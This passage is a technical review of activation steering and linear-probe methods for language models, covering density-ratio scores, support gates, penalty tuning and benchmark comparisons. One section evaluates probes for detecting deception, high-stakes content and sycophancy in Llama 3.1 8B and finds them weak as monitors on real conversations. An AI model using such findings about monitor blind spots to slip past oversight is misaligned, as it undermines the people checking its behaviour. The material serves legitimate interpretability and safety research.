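This is the log ratio of two kernel density estimates. The proof keeps the samples and b fixed, so it does not show that the estimates approach the true densities.

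The limit also gives little information about the method as people would run it. The proof bounds the distance between the two fields by 2π(e^(π²/2ε) - 1). In practice, Dalili and colleagues set ε to the square of the median distance from a sample to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If that distance is less than a right angle, ε is below 2.5 and the bound is above 40. Two such fields cannot differ by more than 4π, about 12.6, so the bound then places no restriction on the difference.

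The bandwidth is also very wide in practice. For each population, b is the squared distance from x to the farthest sample, so that sample gets a kernel value of e^-0.5, or about 0.61. No sample can get more than 1, so being close to the current activation raises a sample's kernel value by a factor of at most 1.65. When Dalili and colleagues gave all samples in a population the same weight, truthfulness times informativeness on Llama 3.1-8B fell from 63.6 to 62.9, which is within the variation between runs. With equal weights, the field is close to the ordinary mean difference of the normalised activations, projected onto the surface of the sphere.

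Much more of the performance comes from a rule for how far to move. COBRAS multiplies the step by

1/(1 + e^(40c)),

where c is the cosine similarity between the activation and the mean-difference direction. The factor is 0.98 at c = -0.1, 0.5 at c = 0 and 0.02 at c = 0.1, so the method nearly stops steering activations that already point the right way. Without this factor, the result fell from 63.6 to 34.3, because the share of informative answers dropped from 88% to 52%. Part of that drop came from larger steps, but even after Dalili and colleagues matched the average step length, the result was only 50.4. The factor does not help every model: on Qwen2.5-7B, a constant factor of one half did better than the default, 71.2 against 68.4.

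### Support gates

The ratio of two densities can be large where both are tiny, so Dalili and colleagues add a separate check that the samples cover the input. They compute one kernel sum over the positive samples and one over the negative samples, both weighted by the potentials, and multiply the two sums. The product is small for an activation far from the data, whatever the ratio is.

They then compare this support with that of reference prompts from the training task. Let r be the fraction of reference prompts with better support than the new prompt. The gate multiplies the steering step by

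min(1, (1 - r)/(1 - p)),

where p is a chosen coverage level. With p = 0.7, a prompt at r = 0.5 gets full steering, one at r = 0.85 gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS evaluates the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses the same value for the whole reply.

Results without a gate show why one is needed. Dalili and colleagues fitted several methods on TruthfulQA, then tested Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They also tried a simpler gate that uses only the distance to the 32nd-nearest negative sample and works with any steering method. Each cell in the table below gives the result without this simpler gate, then with it, in per cent. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the mean-difference direction.

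| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

An adaptive direction alone did not protect the model's other abilities. Ungated COBRAS, which recomputes its direction at every step, almost destroyed the model's performance in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found little harm from ODESteer in their transfer test, where MMLU accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.9%. The rerun gave a similar result on MMLU, but most of the damage appears on GSM8K, which they did not test.

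COBRAS's own gate gives a somewhat better compromise at p = 0.8, with 64.8 on TruthfulQA and 48.6% on GSM8K. COBRAS's in-distribution results, including the 68.1 above, come from steering without the gate, so no single setting both gives the highest truthfulness and preserves math performance.

The gates may also respond partly to a prompt's format. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts each contained five worked examples, unlike the TruthfulQA prompts. The factual questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, and the gate separated them less well from TruthfulQA. On Llama 3.1-8B, the support score separated GSM8K and MMLU prompts from TruthfulQA prompts with AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00, compared with 0.84 for Natural Questions and 0.90 for TriviaQA. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the separation reflects both task and format.

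The nearest-neighbour gate is also sensitive to its threshold, which is a percentile of the distances among the negative samples. Raising it from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut GSM8K accuracy on Llama 3.1-8B from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral-7B, the 98th-percentile threshold also blocked most of the intended steering, leaving a TruthfulQA result of 42.7, compared with 36.9 for the unsteered model.

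### Two comparisons of the same methods

Dalili and colleagues built on the ODESteer code and reran its main baselines on the same four models, with the same judges for truthfulness and informativeness. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the TruthfulQA result from Zhao and colleagues and the second is from the rerun.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | ODESteer | ODESteer's lead over CAA |
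|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0 → 29.1 | 34.7 → 32.8 | 35.0 → 37.9 | 42.2 → 32.1 | 7.2 → -5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 36.9 | 46.4 → 47.3 | 45.9 → 63.2 | 59.9 → 65.2 | 14.0 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.0 → 43.0 | 54.4 → 53.6 | 51.7 → 61.0 | 63.2 → 62.5 | 11.5 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 → 64.8 | 65.8 → 65.0 | 67.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 69.2 | 2.7 → 1.5 |

On Mistral and Llama, ODESteer's lead shrank mainly because CAA improved, by 17 and 9 points. The most likely reason is a difference in steering strength. Zhao and colleagues report trying several strengths for ITI and for another baseline, whose vectors have length 1, but don't report doing so for CAA. Dalili and colleagues tried several strengths for CAA too and kept the best. The results for ITI, which both groups tuned, barely changed.

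The toxicity results are also consistent with much stronger steering in the second comparison. Both groups measured how toxic the models' continuations of toxic prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CAA on Falcon-7B, toxicity fell from 0.244 in the first comparison to 0.076 in the second, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 16 to 76.

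The two groups also calculated truthfulness times informativeness differently. Zhao and colleagues' figures match the product of the two overall percentages, while Dalili and colleagues counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. This difference does not explain ODESteer's smaller lead in the rerun, because multiplying the rerun's overall percentages shrinks the lead further, to 1.4 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama.

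The Falcon-7B result is more puzzling, because ODESteer's own score fell by 10 points. Dalili and colleagues included the same range of T, and both papers reported the same score for the unsteered model and the same toxicity result for ODESteer (0.188). The groups split the TruthfulQA questions somewhat differently for fitting and validation, but that difference seems too small to explain the drop.

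The rerun weakens the case for the nonlinear score, since a well-tuned mean difference came within two points of ODESteer on three models and beat it on the fourth. The rerun also makes the earlier ablation less informative. CAA uses a fixed direction too, so a fixed direction alone cannot explain ITI's low results. However, the same value of T does not give the same distance in the two methods, because CAA multiplies T by the full length of the mean difference. On helpfulness, ODESteer kept a clear lead over CAA only on Llama, where it won 56.3% of comparisons with the unsteered model and CAA won 50.9%.

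A third comparison, in *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. It tested ODESteer and CAA on three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. ODESteer scored 6 to 7 points higher than CAA on TruthfulQA on all three. When the aim was to produce a trait such as sycophancy, CAA had higher average trait scores on Llama-3.2-1B (67 against 17) and Qwen2.5-7B (81 against 12), while ODESteer scored higher on Qwen2.5-1.5B (48 against 28). The trait comparison was not quite even, because Shi and colleagues fitted CAA on 512 examples they had filtered for strong expression of the trait, while the learned baselines used the original training data.

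## Fitting the classifier with few samples in many dimensions

Concept datasets often contain a few thousand statements or fewer, while activations have thousands of entries. Logistic regression can then usually separate the training samples perfectly, in which case no finite weight vector minimizes its loss. The size of the estimated log density ratio therefore depends on a penalty on the weights or on when training stops.

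### How many samples a hyperplane can separate

A linear probe can reach perfect training accuracy on 1,000 linearly independent activations with 4,096 entries each, even if the labels are random. Let y be 1 for positive samples and -1 for negative ones. Requiring the probe's weights w to satisfy w·x = y for every activation x gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. Because the activations are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any choice of labels.

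With more samples, some labellings stop being separable. Thomas Cover counted the rest in 1965, using a geometric theorem that, as Cover and Efron note, Steiner had proved in two and three dimensions in 1826. Suppose a classifier has D free parameters (d weights and a bias). For N points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, the number of separable labellings is

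C(N, D) = 2 × [(N-1 choose 0) + (N-1 choose 1) + ... + (N-1 choose D-1)].

For four points in a plane, D is 3 and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. Dividing the formula by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most D - 1 heads in N - 1 fair coin flips. For activations with 4,096 entries, this share is exactly one half at N = 8,194. The normal approximation in the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives 98% at 8,000 samples and 1% at 8,400.

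Cover's count treats all labellings alike, so it describes labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Labels that depend on the activations are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how much easier for Gaussian activations whose labels follow a logistic model. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true logit, and let both labels be equally common. In the limit of many samples and many entries, unpenalised logistic regression has a finite solution if d/N is below

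h(γ) = the minimum over t of E[max(0, tV - Z)²],

and has none if d/N is above it. Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is another standard normal variable X multiplied by its label, which is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^-γX) and -1 otherwise.

With no signal, h is 1/2, which matches Cover's result. As the signal grows, h falls to zero. At γ = 5, where the best possible classifier is about 89% accurate, h is roughly 0.185, so activations with 4,096 entries would need about 22,000 samples. Unequal classes also lower the threshold. If 90% of the labels are the same and there is no signal, the threshold is 0.255, or about 16,000 samples. In simulations of that case with 4,000 samples, a finite solution existed in every run with d/N below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. The covariance of the activations does not affect the threshold, because an invertible linear map turns one separating hyperplane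 into another. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to the broader family of elliptical distributions and to other models of binary labels.

Separable samples are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for a separating hyperplane at 28 layers for each of six concept datasets and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. Their solver did not always converge, so the count is approximate.

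### What happens without a penalty

If w and b separate the samples, doubling both moves every predicted probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore approach zero but never reach it, and the weights grow for as long as training continues.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w does converge. Its limit is the maximum-margin direction, whose separating hyperplane is as far as possible from the nearest training sample. A sample with a large margin y(w·x + b) adds about e^-margin to the loss. If two samples have margins of 10 and 12, the nearer one contributes about 7 times as much to the loss. Doubling w and b raises the margins to 20 and 24, and the ratio to about 55. As w grows, the nearest samples therefore come to dominate the loss, and further training mostly increases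 their distance from the hyperplane.

Convergence is slow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) gives a rate of 1/log t after t steps of fixed size, which only halves between a thousand steps and a million. The length of w grows just as slowly. With one positive sample at x = 1 and one negative sample at x = -1, gradient descent with steps of size 1 reaches a weight of about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. If the two samples came from the earlier normal populations with means 1 and -1, the true weight would be 2.

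The direction can still be useful. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a classifier with a large margin has guarantees about its accuracy on new samples. Soudry and colleagues show that further training can improve the classifier even while the loss on validation data rises. A concept score may therefore rank new activations better while its estimates of the log ratios get worse.

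### What a strong penalty does

A penalty on the weights gives the problem a finite solution. With mean log loss and a penalty of (λ/2)|w|², setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

λw = average over the samples of (label - p) x,

where the label is 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability. As λ approaches zero on separable samples, the solution tends to the maximum-margin direction, as Sadeghi and Becker note.

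At the other extreme, a large λ forces the weights to be small, and with balanced classes every p is close to 1/2. Each positive sample then contributes x/2 to the average and each negative sample contributes -x/2. Since each class makes up half of the samples, the average is (μ+ - μ-)/4, and so

w ≈ δ/(4λ).

With a heavy penalty, logistic regression therefore gives the direction of the mean difference. If a fraction π of the samples is positive, the unpenalised bias moves every p to π instead, and w is approximately π(1 - π)δ/λ, which has the same direction.

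A better approximation, which also covers the cases in between, is that p is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the logit when logits are small. Substituting this into the equation gives w ≈ (Σx + 4λI)^-1 δ, where Σx is the pooled covariance and I is the identity matrix. This vector has the same direction as (Σ + 4λI)^-1 δ, the Fisher direction with 4λ added to the variance in every direction. The covariance correction remains in directions where the within-class variance is well above 4λ and disappears where it is well below.

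In the earlier example with a truth entry and a length entry, the unpenalised direction is 39 degrees from δ, and setting λ = 1 reduces the angle to about 9 degrees. The penalty also shrinks the score of the positive mean from 5.56 to about 0.34, so a probe with a reasonable direction can still greatly understate the evidence.

Sadeghi and Becker use the same kind of family, (Σ + λI)^-1 δ, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer samples than dimensions. They show that in this case, reducing λ to zero gives the part of δ that is perpendicular to all within-class variation in the training data, rather than the Fisher direction. Training samples of the same class all get exactly the same score along this direction, but new samples will not.

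### Standardising the entries

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before fitting changes which weights the penalty favours. Like any other linear change of coordinates, it leaves the scores of an unpenalised fit unchanged if that fit has a finite solution. Let s be an entry's standard deviation over all training samples. Standardising changes the entry's mean difference from δ to δ/s, so its weight in the large-penalty limit is δ/(4λs). Converting back to the original coordinates divides the weight by s again, giving δ/(4λs²). The limiting direction is therefore the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance, which corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations.

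Suppose two uncorrelated entries have within-class standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the class means differ by 1 in both. Without standardising, the limiting direction is (1, 1). Almost all the within-class variance of the score then comes from the first entry, and the score classifies only 54% of normally distributed samples correctly. With standardising, the limiting direction is (0.0125, 1), and the score classifies 69% correctly. Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few entries with high variance do not dominate the choice of λ.

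Standardising can also do harm when the concept shifts a few high-variance entries and the others are mostly noise, because dividing by the standard deviations gives thousands of noisy entries more influence. If the samples are separable, standardising matters even without a penalty. The maximum-margin direction depends on the distances between samples, and rescaling an entry changes these distances and can change which samples are nearest to the hyperplane.

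### Populations that barely overlap

Samples can also be separable in one dimension if the two populations lie far apart. Choi and colleagues consider normal populations with means m and -m and variance 1, for which the log density ratio is 2mx. With m = 3 and 100 samples from each population, there is a 76% chance that all the samples from the first population lie above zero and all those from the second lie below it. With m = 5, the chance is still 56% for a million samples from each. When the samples are separated in this way, logistic regression has no finite solution, even though the true weight for m = 5 is only 10. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m².

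A classifier can be almost perfect and still estimate the density ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They measure the gap between the two populations by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log density ratio over the positive population. In Choi and colleagues' example, the divergence is 2m² nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or 18 nats for m = 3. Rhodes and colleagues found that estimates were often severely inaccurate above about 20 nats.

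They ruled out other explanations to show that a shortage of samples is enough to cause the problem. They took two normal distributions centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth, and gave the classifier the correct quadratic form with a single unknown parameter. They found the minimum of the loss by grid search, which ruled out optimisation failure. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the true value. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The divergence in this example is 13.3 nats, which is below the limit of 20, so that limit is a rule of thumb.

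For Gaussian populations with a shared covariance, 20 nats corresponds to a best possible accuracy of 99.9%. Probes for many concepts are far less accurate, so when their training samples are separable, the cause is probably the number of dimensions rather than a gap between the populations. Both causes may contribute for simple city statements, which probes often classify with over 99% accuracy.

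### Three remedies and their costs

Rhodes and colleagues bridge the gap with intermediate distributions. They pair positive and negative samples at random and mix each pair in gradually changing proportions:

x_k = √(1 - α_k²) x_0 + α_k x_m,

where x_0 is the positive sample, x_m is the negative one, and α_k rises from 0 to 1. They then train a classifier between each pair of neighbouring mixtures and add up the estimated log ratios. With m = 5 in the normal example, one could use ten steps that each move the mean by 1. Neighbouring populations would then overlap heavily, each log ratio would have a slope of 1, and the slopes would add up to the correct value of 10.

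The method requires several classifiers and a search over the number and spacing of the mixtures. Each classifier is trained on only its own two mixtures but then has to score every activation. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, though they say it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) later addressed the density chasm with multinomial logistic regression, which distinguishes more than two distributions at once.

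Intermediate distributions do not solve the problem of too many dimensions. If 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each are linearly independent, some w gives every positive sample a score of 1 and every negative sample a score of -1. Every sample of the k-th mixture then scores exactly √(1 - α_k²) - α_k, regardless of which positive and negative samples are paired. This score decreases as k increases, so a hyperplane separates each mixture from the next, and each classifier again has no finite solution.

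Choi and colleagues instead estimate the ratio in the feature space of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that they train to map both sets of samples together to a standard normal distribution. In an example with two-dimensional Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), a classifier on the output of a pretrained flow estimated the ratios much better than a classifier on the original data. Training the same network only to classify left the samples spread out much as before and gave poor estimates. For activations, this method requires a generative model of thousands of dimensions, which is hard to learn from a few thousand samples. The flow also keeps all the dimensions, and a score that is linear in its output generally does not correspond to a single direction in the original space.

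Reducing the number of dimensions reduces the number of samples needed. In the earlier case where 4,096 entries need about 22,000 samples, 50 features would need about 270. Jiao and colleagues prove a similar gain for neural networks. If a smaller representation retains everything relevant to the prediction, their error bound depends on the dimension of that representation instead of the original dimension. The ratio in the smaller space is then an average of the original ratio over all inputs with the same representation.

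However, the reduction may discard evidence. Principal component analysis, the most common method, keeps the directions with the most variance, which need not be those that separate the classes. In the example with truth and length, the direction of greatest variance is (0.87, 0.48), which is 29 degrees from the truth axis. A classifier that uses only the projection onto this direction is 75% accurate, compared with 84% for the truth entry alone and 95% for both entries.

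### RAPTOR and the choice of penalty

RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe) keeps all the dimensions and tunes the penalty strength λ instead. Gao and colleagues standardise the entries with means and standard deviations from the training samples only. They fit a logistic regression for each of 100 values of λ spanning six orders of magnitude, and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy on validation samples. They then refit on the training and validation samples together and convert the weights back to the original coordinates.

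The tests covered six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, with five random splits for each combination of model and dataset. The table compares RAPTOR, a fixed λ of one over the number of training samples (the scikit-learn default), and the mean difference. Each cell gives the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models, at the layer that did best on validation data.

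| Dataset | Fixed penalty | RAPTOR | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (STSA) | 92.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| City statements | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Common claims | 67.1 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| CounterFact | 80.0 | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 70.2 | 76.1 | 69.9 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 91.7 | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Average | 83.6 | 86.6 | 82.7 |

Tuning helps most where the concept is hard to detect. On common claims, a dataset of true and false general statements, the probe did worse than the mean difference with the default penalty, which was too weak, but 3.5 points better with the tuned one. On city statements, the penalty hardly mattered. RAPTOR roughly matched xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, which averaged 86.4%.

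The comparison with the mean difference doesn't show how much the covariance correction contributes. Gao and colleagues computed the mean difference from the raw activations, while RAPTOR standardises them, so RAPTOR's direction would have differed from the mean difference even with an extremely strong penalty.

They also measured how much each direction changes with the data by refitting it 20 times, each time without a random fifth of the samples. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the resulting directions over all pairs of runs and all layers. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for RAPTOR, 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two runs share about 80% of their samples, so directions fitted to entirely new data would agree less.

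A harder test would be to fit the probe separately on two halves of the data. In Gao and colleagues' theoretical model, each fitted direction is the true direction plus perpendicular noise, and the noise in two independent fits is almost uncorrelated, so the cosine between the fits is about the square of the cosine between either fit and the true direction. A cosine of 0.81 between the fits would put each about 26 degrees from the true direction. This test does not detect a bias that both fits share, such as a pull towards the mean difference caused by a strong penalty.

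RAPTOR chooses λ by validation accuracy, which suits classification better than scoring. Accuracy depends only on which side of the hyperplane a sample falls, not on the size of its score. If several penalties reach the same validation accuracy, the algorithm keeps the strongest one, which also shrinks the scores the most. Gao and colleagues use the probe's logit to decide how far to steer, so λ also affects the strength of steering.

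### Checking the score on held-out samples

To get a density-ratio score, a researcher should first split the data by source text. All tokens from each text should stay in the same part, as should both members of each contrastive pair and all statements about each subject. Otherwise, the probe can learn facts about particular texts and then be tested on the same texts.

Gao and colleagues checked this on CounterFact, which contains true and false statements about named subjects. When they kept all statements about a subject on the same side of the split, RAPTOR's lead over xRFM fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points for RAPTOR and 3.4 points for xRFM, although one would expect a stricter split to lower it. One possible reason is that the data pair a true and a false statement about the same subject. If the true statement is in the training data and the false one is in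 the test data, a classifier that has memorised the subject as "true" would get the false statement wrong.

The penalty should be the one that gives the lowest log loss on validation texts, because log loss reflects errors in the size of the scores as well as their sign. In the example with means 1 and -1, the correct logit, 2x, has an expected loss of 0.356. The overconfident logit 5x has the same accuracy, 84%, but an expected loss of 0.496.

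The next step is to check calibration on held-out texts, for instance by fitting a second logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input. A well-calibrated score gets a slope of 1 and, with balanced classes, an intercept of 0. The overconfident score 5x would get a slope of 0.4, and multiplying the score by that slope corrects it. A score shrunk by a strong penalty gets a slope above 1. The second fit has two parameters, so it needs far fewer samples than fitting the probe.

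Log loss on a final test set, which the researcher has not used for any of these choices, also shows how much the two populations differ. Let m(x) be the average of p+(x) and p-(x). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, from p+ to m and from p- to m. It is 0 if the populations are identical and log 2, about 0.693, if they do not overlap. With balanced classes, the true class probability is p+(x)/(2m(x)), and substituting this into the expected log loss gives

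smallest possible loss = log 2 - Jensen-Shannon divergence.

No classifier can do better, so log 2 minus a probe's expected loss is a lower bound on the divergence. In the example, the logit 2x gives a bound equal to the divergence, 0.337, while the logit 5x gives 0.197. A test set gives an estimate of the bound, with sampling error.

The bound gives little information about populations that barely overlap. For normal populations, the divergence is 0.689 with means 3 and -3, and 0.693 with means 5 and -5. These values are too close to distinguish with a test set of a few hundred texts, even though the average log density ratio among positive samples is 18 in the first case and 50 in the second.

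## Which direction detects a concept better

The logistic and mean-difference directions usually do about equally well on concepts that are easy to detect. On harder concepts, the logistic direction tends to do better on texts like its training data, but this lead often shrinks on texts from a new source and sometimes reverses. Most comparisons measure only how well a direction ranks activations, not whether its scores are accurate log density ratios.

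### Five hundred synthetic concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the instruction-tuned versions of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from a list of labels for features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labelled data to break activations down into many rarely active features.

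For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples, which were replies to instructions that incorporated the concept. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's replies to other instructions and were the same for every concept. The test set had about 72 more examples per concept. Some were hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a finance concept, for example, a hard negative might be a text about a river bank.

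The probe was a logistic regression on single tokens, and every token of a positive text was labeled positive. The table shows AUROC at four layers, averaged over concepts. "Word counts" is a logistic regression that uses the words of the text instead of activations.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
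| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the mean difference and the probe, but their benchmark leaves little room for one, because word counts alone score within 0.03 of both. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive training examples while Gemma wrote the negatives, so a direction can separate them partly by which model wrote them. The hard negatives make this less useful, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

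The two methods differ more when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to the test data, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that are flagged). Averaged over the four layers, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the mean difference and from 0.91 to 0.69 for the probe. The mean difference had the higher F1 at every layer. With so few positives, F1 depends mostly on the highest-scoring negatives, which have little influence on AUROC.

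The same directions differed much more in steering, where the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both scored far below the 0.894 that Wu and colleagues got by prompting the model.

### Correcting for within-class covariance

In the RAPTOR comparison, the tuned logistic probe's lead over the mean difference was smallest on city statements, the easiest dataset, and largest on hate speech, one of the hardest. Part of that lead may come from standardising the entries.

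Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the directions in their family, (Σ + λI)^-1 δ, detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six cases, the best detector was further from the mean difference than the best steering direction was, so some covariance correction always helped detection.

### Three safety-relevant behaviours

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares the two directions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using test data from both the training source and new sources. The training data came from 306 facts for deception, 1,500 messages per class for high stakes and 1,368 replies per class for sycophancy. The logistic probe used standardised activations, a penalty strength of 10 and no intercept.

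The new sources differ from the training data by varying amounts. AI Liar has 54 examples in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the instructions, as in the training data. Roleplaying has 742 examples in which the honest and deceptive answers differ. The high-stakes test set has 2,984 real conversations, and the sycophancy test set has 1,000 arithmetic examples in the same template as the training data. The table shows AUROC for the last token and for the average over tokens.

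| Test data | Mean difference, last token | Logistic, last token | Mean difference, average | Logistic, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, training source | 0.948 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.554 | 0.654 | 0.706 |
| High stakes, training source | 0.885 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| Real conversations | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
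| Sycophancy, training source | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| Arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.825 |

With last-token activations, the logistic direction clearly beat the mean difference on the training source for deception and high stakes, but did not beat it on any new source. Its score on Roleplaying fell to 0.554, barely above chance. With averaged scores, it still led by 0.02 to 0.05 on three of the four new sources. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only for the real conversations (0.76 to 0.79 for the logistic direction, 0.72 to 0.75 for the mean difference).

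The last-token failures in deception may come from the training format. Each training fact stops five words early, so its last token is in the middle of a sentence, while the test answers are complete. The logistic direction may have fitted variation specific to mid-sentence tokens.

AUROC also hides a large difference among the highest scores, this time in favour of the logistic direction. At a 1% false-positive rate on high-stakes messages from the training source, the averaged logistic score detected 86% of the positives and the averaged mean-difference score detected 40%, although their AUROCs were 0.993 and 0.962. On the real conversations, they detected only 5% and 2%, so neither direction would be much use as a monitor at that false-positive rate.

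The choice of layer may have favoured the mean difference slightly, because the paper selects each detection layer by the mean difference's own AUROC.

### Steering with the same directions

The same paper also steers with the averaged directions, adding each to a block of five neighbouring layers. Its main measure comes from asking the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour. A value of 0 means steering a negative transcript did not change the answer, and 1 means it shifted the answer by the usual difference between negative and positive transcripts. The table shows the effect at the largest multiplier, 2.

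| Test data | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, training source | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| AI Liar | 0.05 | -0.09 |
| Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| High stakes, training source | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Sycophancy, training source | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row, but its effect on sycophancy was erratic. At a multiplier of 1 it was -0.53, the opposite of the intended effect. A logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight gave a third direction, whose effect rose steadily to 0.81 on the same data.

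Steering that changed the model's verdict on a transcript did not reliably change what the model wrote. Another language model rated the steered replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. On high-stakes prompts from the training source, the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54 with the mean difference and to 5.25 with the logistic direction. On the real conversations, even the mean difference raised it only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, the mean difference at a multiplier of 1 raised the rating from 1.08 to 9.71, but coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88.

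The comparison may also have used smaller steps along the logistic direction. The paper scales each direction so that a multiplier of 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one, but only the mean difference, δ, can do this exactly. A step along the logistic direction can only match the positive mean's logistic score, and its length is then the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the paper scaled the logistic direction this way, part of the difference in effect comes from step length.

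### How far the directions agree

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the average cosine between the logistic and mean-difference directions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it is 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty. For Qwen3.6 27B, it is 0.98 for compassion and 0.80 for honesty. The paper attributes the 0.80 to overlap between the classes, which makes the logistic direction rotate away from the mean difference to classify more samples correctly.

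Overlap alone cannot cause this rotation, because if both classes are round Gaussian clouds, the logistic direction is parallel to δ no matter how much they overlap. The two directions differ only if within-class covariance tilts the Fisher direction away from δ, and the penalty then determines how much of that tilt remains in the logistic direction.

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, one can work out how the three causes interact. At the minimum of the penalised loss, λw equals the average of (label - p)x. For Gaussian data this average is a multiple of δ minus BΣw, where B is the average of p(1 - p) over all samples. Solving for w shows that the logistic direction is parallel to

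(Σ + (λ/B)I)^-1 δ.

This generalises the earlier approximation for a strong penalty, where B was close to 1/4. When the classes are far apart, nearly every p is close to 0 or 1, so B is small, the same λ acts as a much stronger penalty, and the direction stays close to δ. When the classes overlap, B is larger and more of the covariance correction remains.

The earlier example with a truth entry and a length entry shows how large the effect is. The table gives the angle between the logistic direction and δ.

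| Setting | Truth means at 1 and -1 | Truth means at 5 and -5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8, no penalty | 39° | 39° |
| Correlation 0.8, λ = 0.01 | 36° | 11° |
| No correlation, any penalty | 0° | 0° |

The cosines in the middle row are 0.81 and 0.98. Overlap can therefore explain a difference like the one in Qwen, but only together with correlated variation and a penalty.

The paper fits its logistic regression with scikit-learn's default penalty setting, C = 1, on activations from 50 honesty scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest reply. For these 100 samples, C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.01. The formula describes large samples, so it is only a rough guide for a sample this small.

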